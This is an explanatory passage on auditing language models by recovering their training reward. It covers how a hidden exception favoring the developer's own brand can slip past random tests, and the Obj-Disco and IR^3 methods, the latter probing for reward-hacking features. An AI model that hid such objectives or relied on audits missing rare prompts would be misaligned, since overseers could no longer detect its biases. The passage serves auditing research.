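A reward that correctly predicts new outputs reflects a consistent difference between the trained model and whatever the auditor compared it with, at least on prompts like those in the test. An auditor can use such a reward to compare two versions of a model or to flag outputs for a person to check. It may still be poor at choosing between answers from one model, since Wiliński and colleagues found that a discriminator with a high AUC selected only slightly better answers.

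Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a recovered reward matches the training reward when another candidate reward makes different predictions only on rare prompts. Suppose a developer's training reward favors honest product advice but gives a higher score for recommending the developer's own brand. If only one prompt in 10,000 mentions a product the developer sells, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them. A recovered reward that omits the exception could then predict every response in the test. An auditor who suspects the exception can write prompts about those products, but a random test is unlikely to reveal it.

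The best way to check a method is to train a model on a known objective and see whether the method recovers it. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) does this with Obj-Disco, which describes objectives in ordinary language. In one experiment, the training reward was a weighted sum of three written criteria, so the researchers could compare the recovered criteria with the real ones. They also used public reward models, whose criteria nobody has written down, and report that Obj-Disco was the only method whose fit consistently exceeded 90%. The experiment with known criteria is stronger evidence, although those criteria had a form that suits the method. A high fit to a public reward model doesn't show what accounts for the rest of the reward.

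None of these tests examines what the model represents internally. *IR$^3$* (2026) comes closer by using interpretability tools to look for features in a recovered reward that correspond to reward hacking. It uses a separate reward network because DPO's implicit reward is tied to the policy's own probabilities and is hard to break into parts. But the features it finds belong to the reward network, which can score outputs correctly using different internal computations from those the audited model uses to produce them. To test for a represented goal, researchers would have to alter the suspected features inside the audited model and check whether its outputs change as expected if those features represent the goal, including on prompts where the goal and mere habits would lead to different outputs.
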